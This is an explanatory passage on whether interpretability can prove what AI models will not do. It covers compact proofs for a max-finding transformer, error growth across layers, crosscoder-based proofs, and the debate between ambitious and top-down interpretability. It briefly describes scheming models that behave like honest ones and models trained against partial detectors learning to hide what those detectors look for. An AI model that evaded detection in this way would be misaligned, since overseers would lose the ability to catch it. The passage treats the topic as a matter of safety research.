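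Moving a component out of "the rest" and into the account can only help us tighten the limit, so this task gives no direct reason to prefer fewer components. But the whole network, taken as its own explanation, leaves nothing out, and we still can't check it on every input. Smallness therefore seems to matter indirectly, because only a short account is practical to check. Even so, what we need to keep down is the work of checking, which may have little to do with the number of components.

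Limited coverage also makes checking easier. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that an observation about attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most, still holds within a bounded region around that input. Such a certificate could help rule out a behaviour near the inputs someone has examined, but it doesn't cover an unfamiliar jailbreak.

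### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

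Researchers found that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. This explanation includes the network's only head, so it is not small if size is judged by how many components are left out.

A compact proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy, and a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this kind. For parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the program substitutes whatever values would lower accuracy the most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

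The most direct proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A shorter one uses the way attention averages over the numbers. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, the proof only needs to check inputs that end in 12, have 40 as their largest number, and contain at most one other number, either 5 or 9. If the network gets those right, it must also get the original right. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

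| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the link between size and attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with cruder limits on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 loses 25 more points. The last row shows how much the treatment of worst cases matters. The cruder version adds two quantities that depend on the same number but allows that number to have a different value in each, which can't happen in the network.

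Gross and colleagues also found that better explanations gave better guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention really did depend almost entirely on size. Researchers can therefore use the guarantee to test an explanation, and they can't pass the test by choosing easy inputs.

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy doesn't rule out any particular mistake. It leaves nearly 790,000 inputs unaccounted for, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. In a problem this small, we could run the remaining inputs one by one, but a language model has too many possible inputs for that, so the proof itself would have to rule out the behaviour on every input.

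### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle to longer and deeper proofs is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Gross and colleagues approximated the network's attention calculation by its single most important pattern, and the error was small. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large to give a useful guarantee.

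The same thing happens from layer to layer. If a layer can magnify an existing error by a factor K and adds a new error of at most δ, the limit on the error after layer l is

εₗ = K · εₗ₋₁ + δ.

With K = 2, δ = 0.01 and no error at the start, the upper limit on the error after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. The actual errors may mostly cancel, but the proof can't rely on this without a justification. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about what typically happens, which would not guarantee anything about rare cases.

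Later work has extended the method but has not removed this obstacle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a 2024 study of networks that learn algebraic operations, proved accuracy guarantees close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of its networks. The proofs showed that its explanation was more complete than earlier ones for the same task.

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared list of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the guarantee was informative within a single MLP layer but not for the full model. Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid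 this overlap made the features more separable. In one layer, the strongest feature at each neuron could then reproduce 63% of what the full set did, up from 10%.

### The case for understanding everything

These failures might be a reason to stop aiming for complete explanations, as the DeepMind team did, or to work harder to find them. Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, argued for working harder in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the programmer may hold on to a false picture for a long time. A proper debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Exposing them would matter most for a model that schemes, since its behaviour might look the same as an honest model's.

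He also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Developers who understood the method would have a better idea of which changes might break it. One commenter added that training a model against a partial detector encourages the model to hide what the detector looks for, and that a fuller understanding might be harder to evade.

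Leo Gao thinks progress is measurable even without a precise definition of full understanding. Researchers can replace a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs. By the strictest such measures, he says, every existing method scores zero, so there is plenty of room to improve. He sees OpenAI's weight-sparse models as evidence of progress, because their circuits need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for tasks roughly as complex as indirect object identification. The 2022 circuit for that task has 26 heads, each with 64 channels. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining existing ones. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to use what his team learns from it to build a larger one.

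Another commenter doubted that the goal is attainable, because the world is very detailed, a capable model absorbs much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. Looking up the relevant part whenever a question arises would not make the answer certain, since ruling out that something elsewhere in the model overturns it requires an account of the whole model. Researchers could settle for a strong argument instead, but backup components and components that work against the behaviour make even that difficult. The commenter asked how the ambitious programme would differ from the pragmatic one if it settled for that.

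Compact proofs partly answer this. A computer checks the guarantee for the number-comparing network, so nobody has to keep 16.8 million inputs in mind to trust it. But the commenter wanted human understanding without handing the work to another system, and the unexplained errors have so far prevented such proofs for whole language models. Leo Gao himself grants that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the possible benefit justifies trying.

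### The objection from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability is a bad bet. They think neural networks are like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule, because a system with countless weakly connected parts is easier to understand through its large-scale patterns. They also argue that a detailed account of a model that fills terabytes can't be short enough for a person to grasp, though researchers want both. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, we could probably have built a far simpler model.

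The number-comparing network has a short explanation, and one line of ordinary code could replace it. We use neural networks to recognise pedestrians because nobody has found a line of code that can do it. A short explanation of everything a language model does is therefore very unlikely, though individual behaviours may still have one.

Their argument about rare cases bears most directly on ruling out a behaviour. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and those situations are often the dangerous ones. A compressed account is likely to leave them out first. They also cite the field's record. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task, and the components they found did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

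Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that represent something like honesty, and then strengthening or suppressing them. Anthropic used such patterns in its audit of Sonnet 4.5. They can help detect or change a behaviour, but they also compress the model, so they are just as likely to miss the rare cases. Choosing larger units therefore isn't enough to give a team a guarantee.

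Developers may sometimes be able to rule out a behaviour without explaining the model at all. If software blocks a certain token from the model's output, they can prove that users will never see it, whatever happens inside the network. They can't do the same for dangerous advice, because it has no fixed wording and nobody can list every sentence to block.
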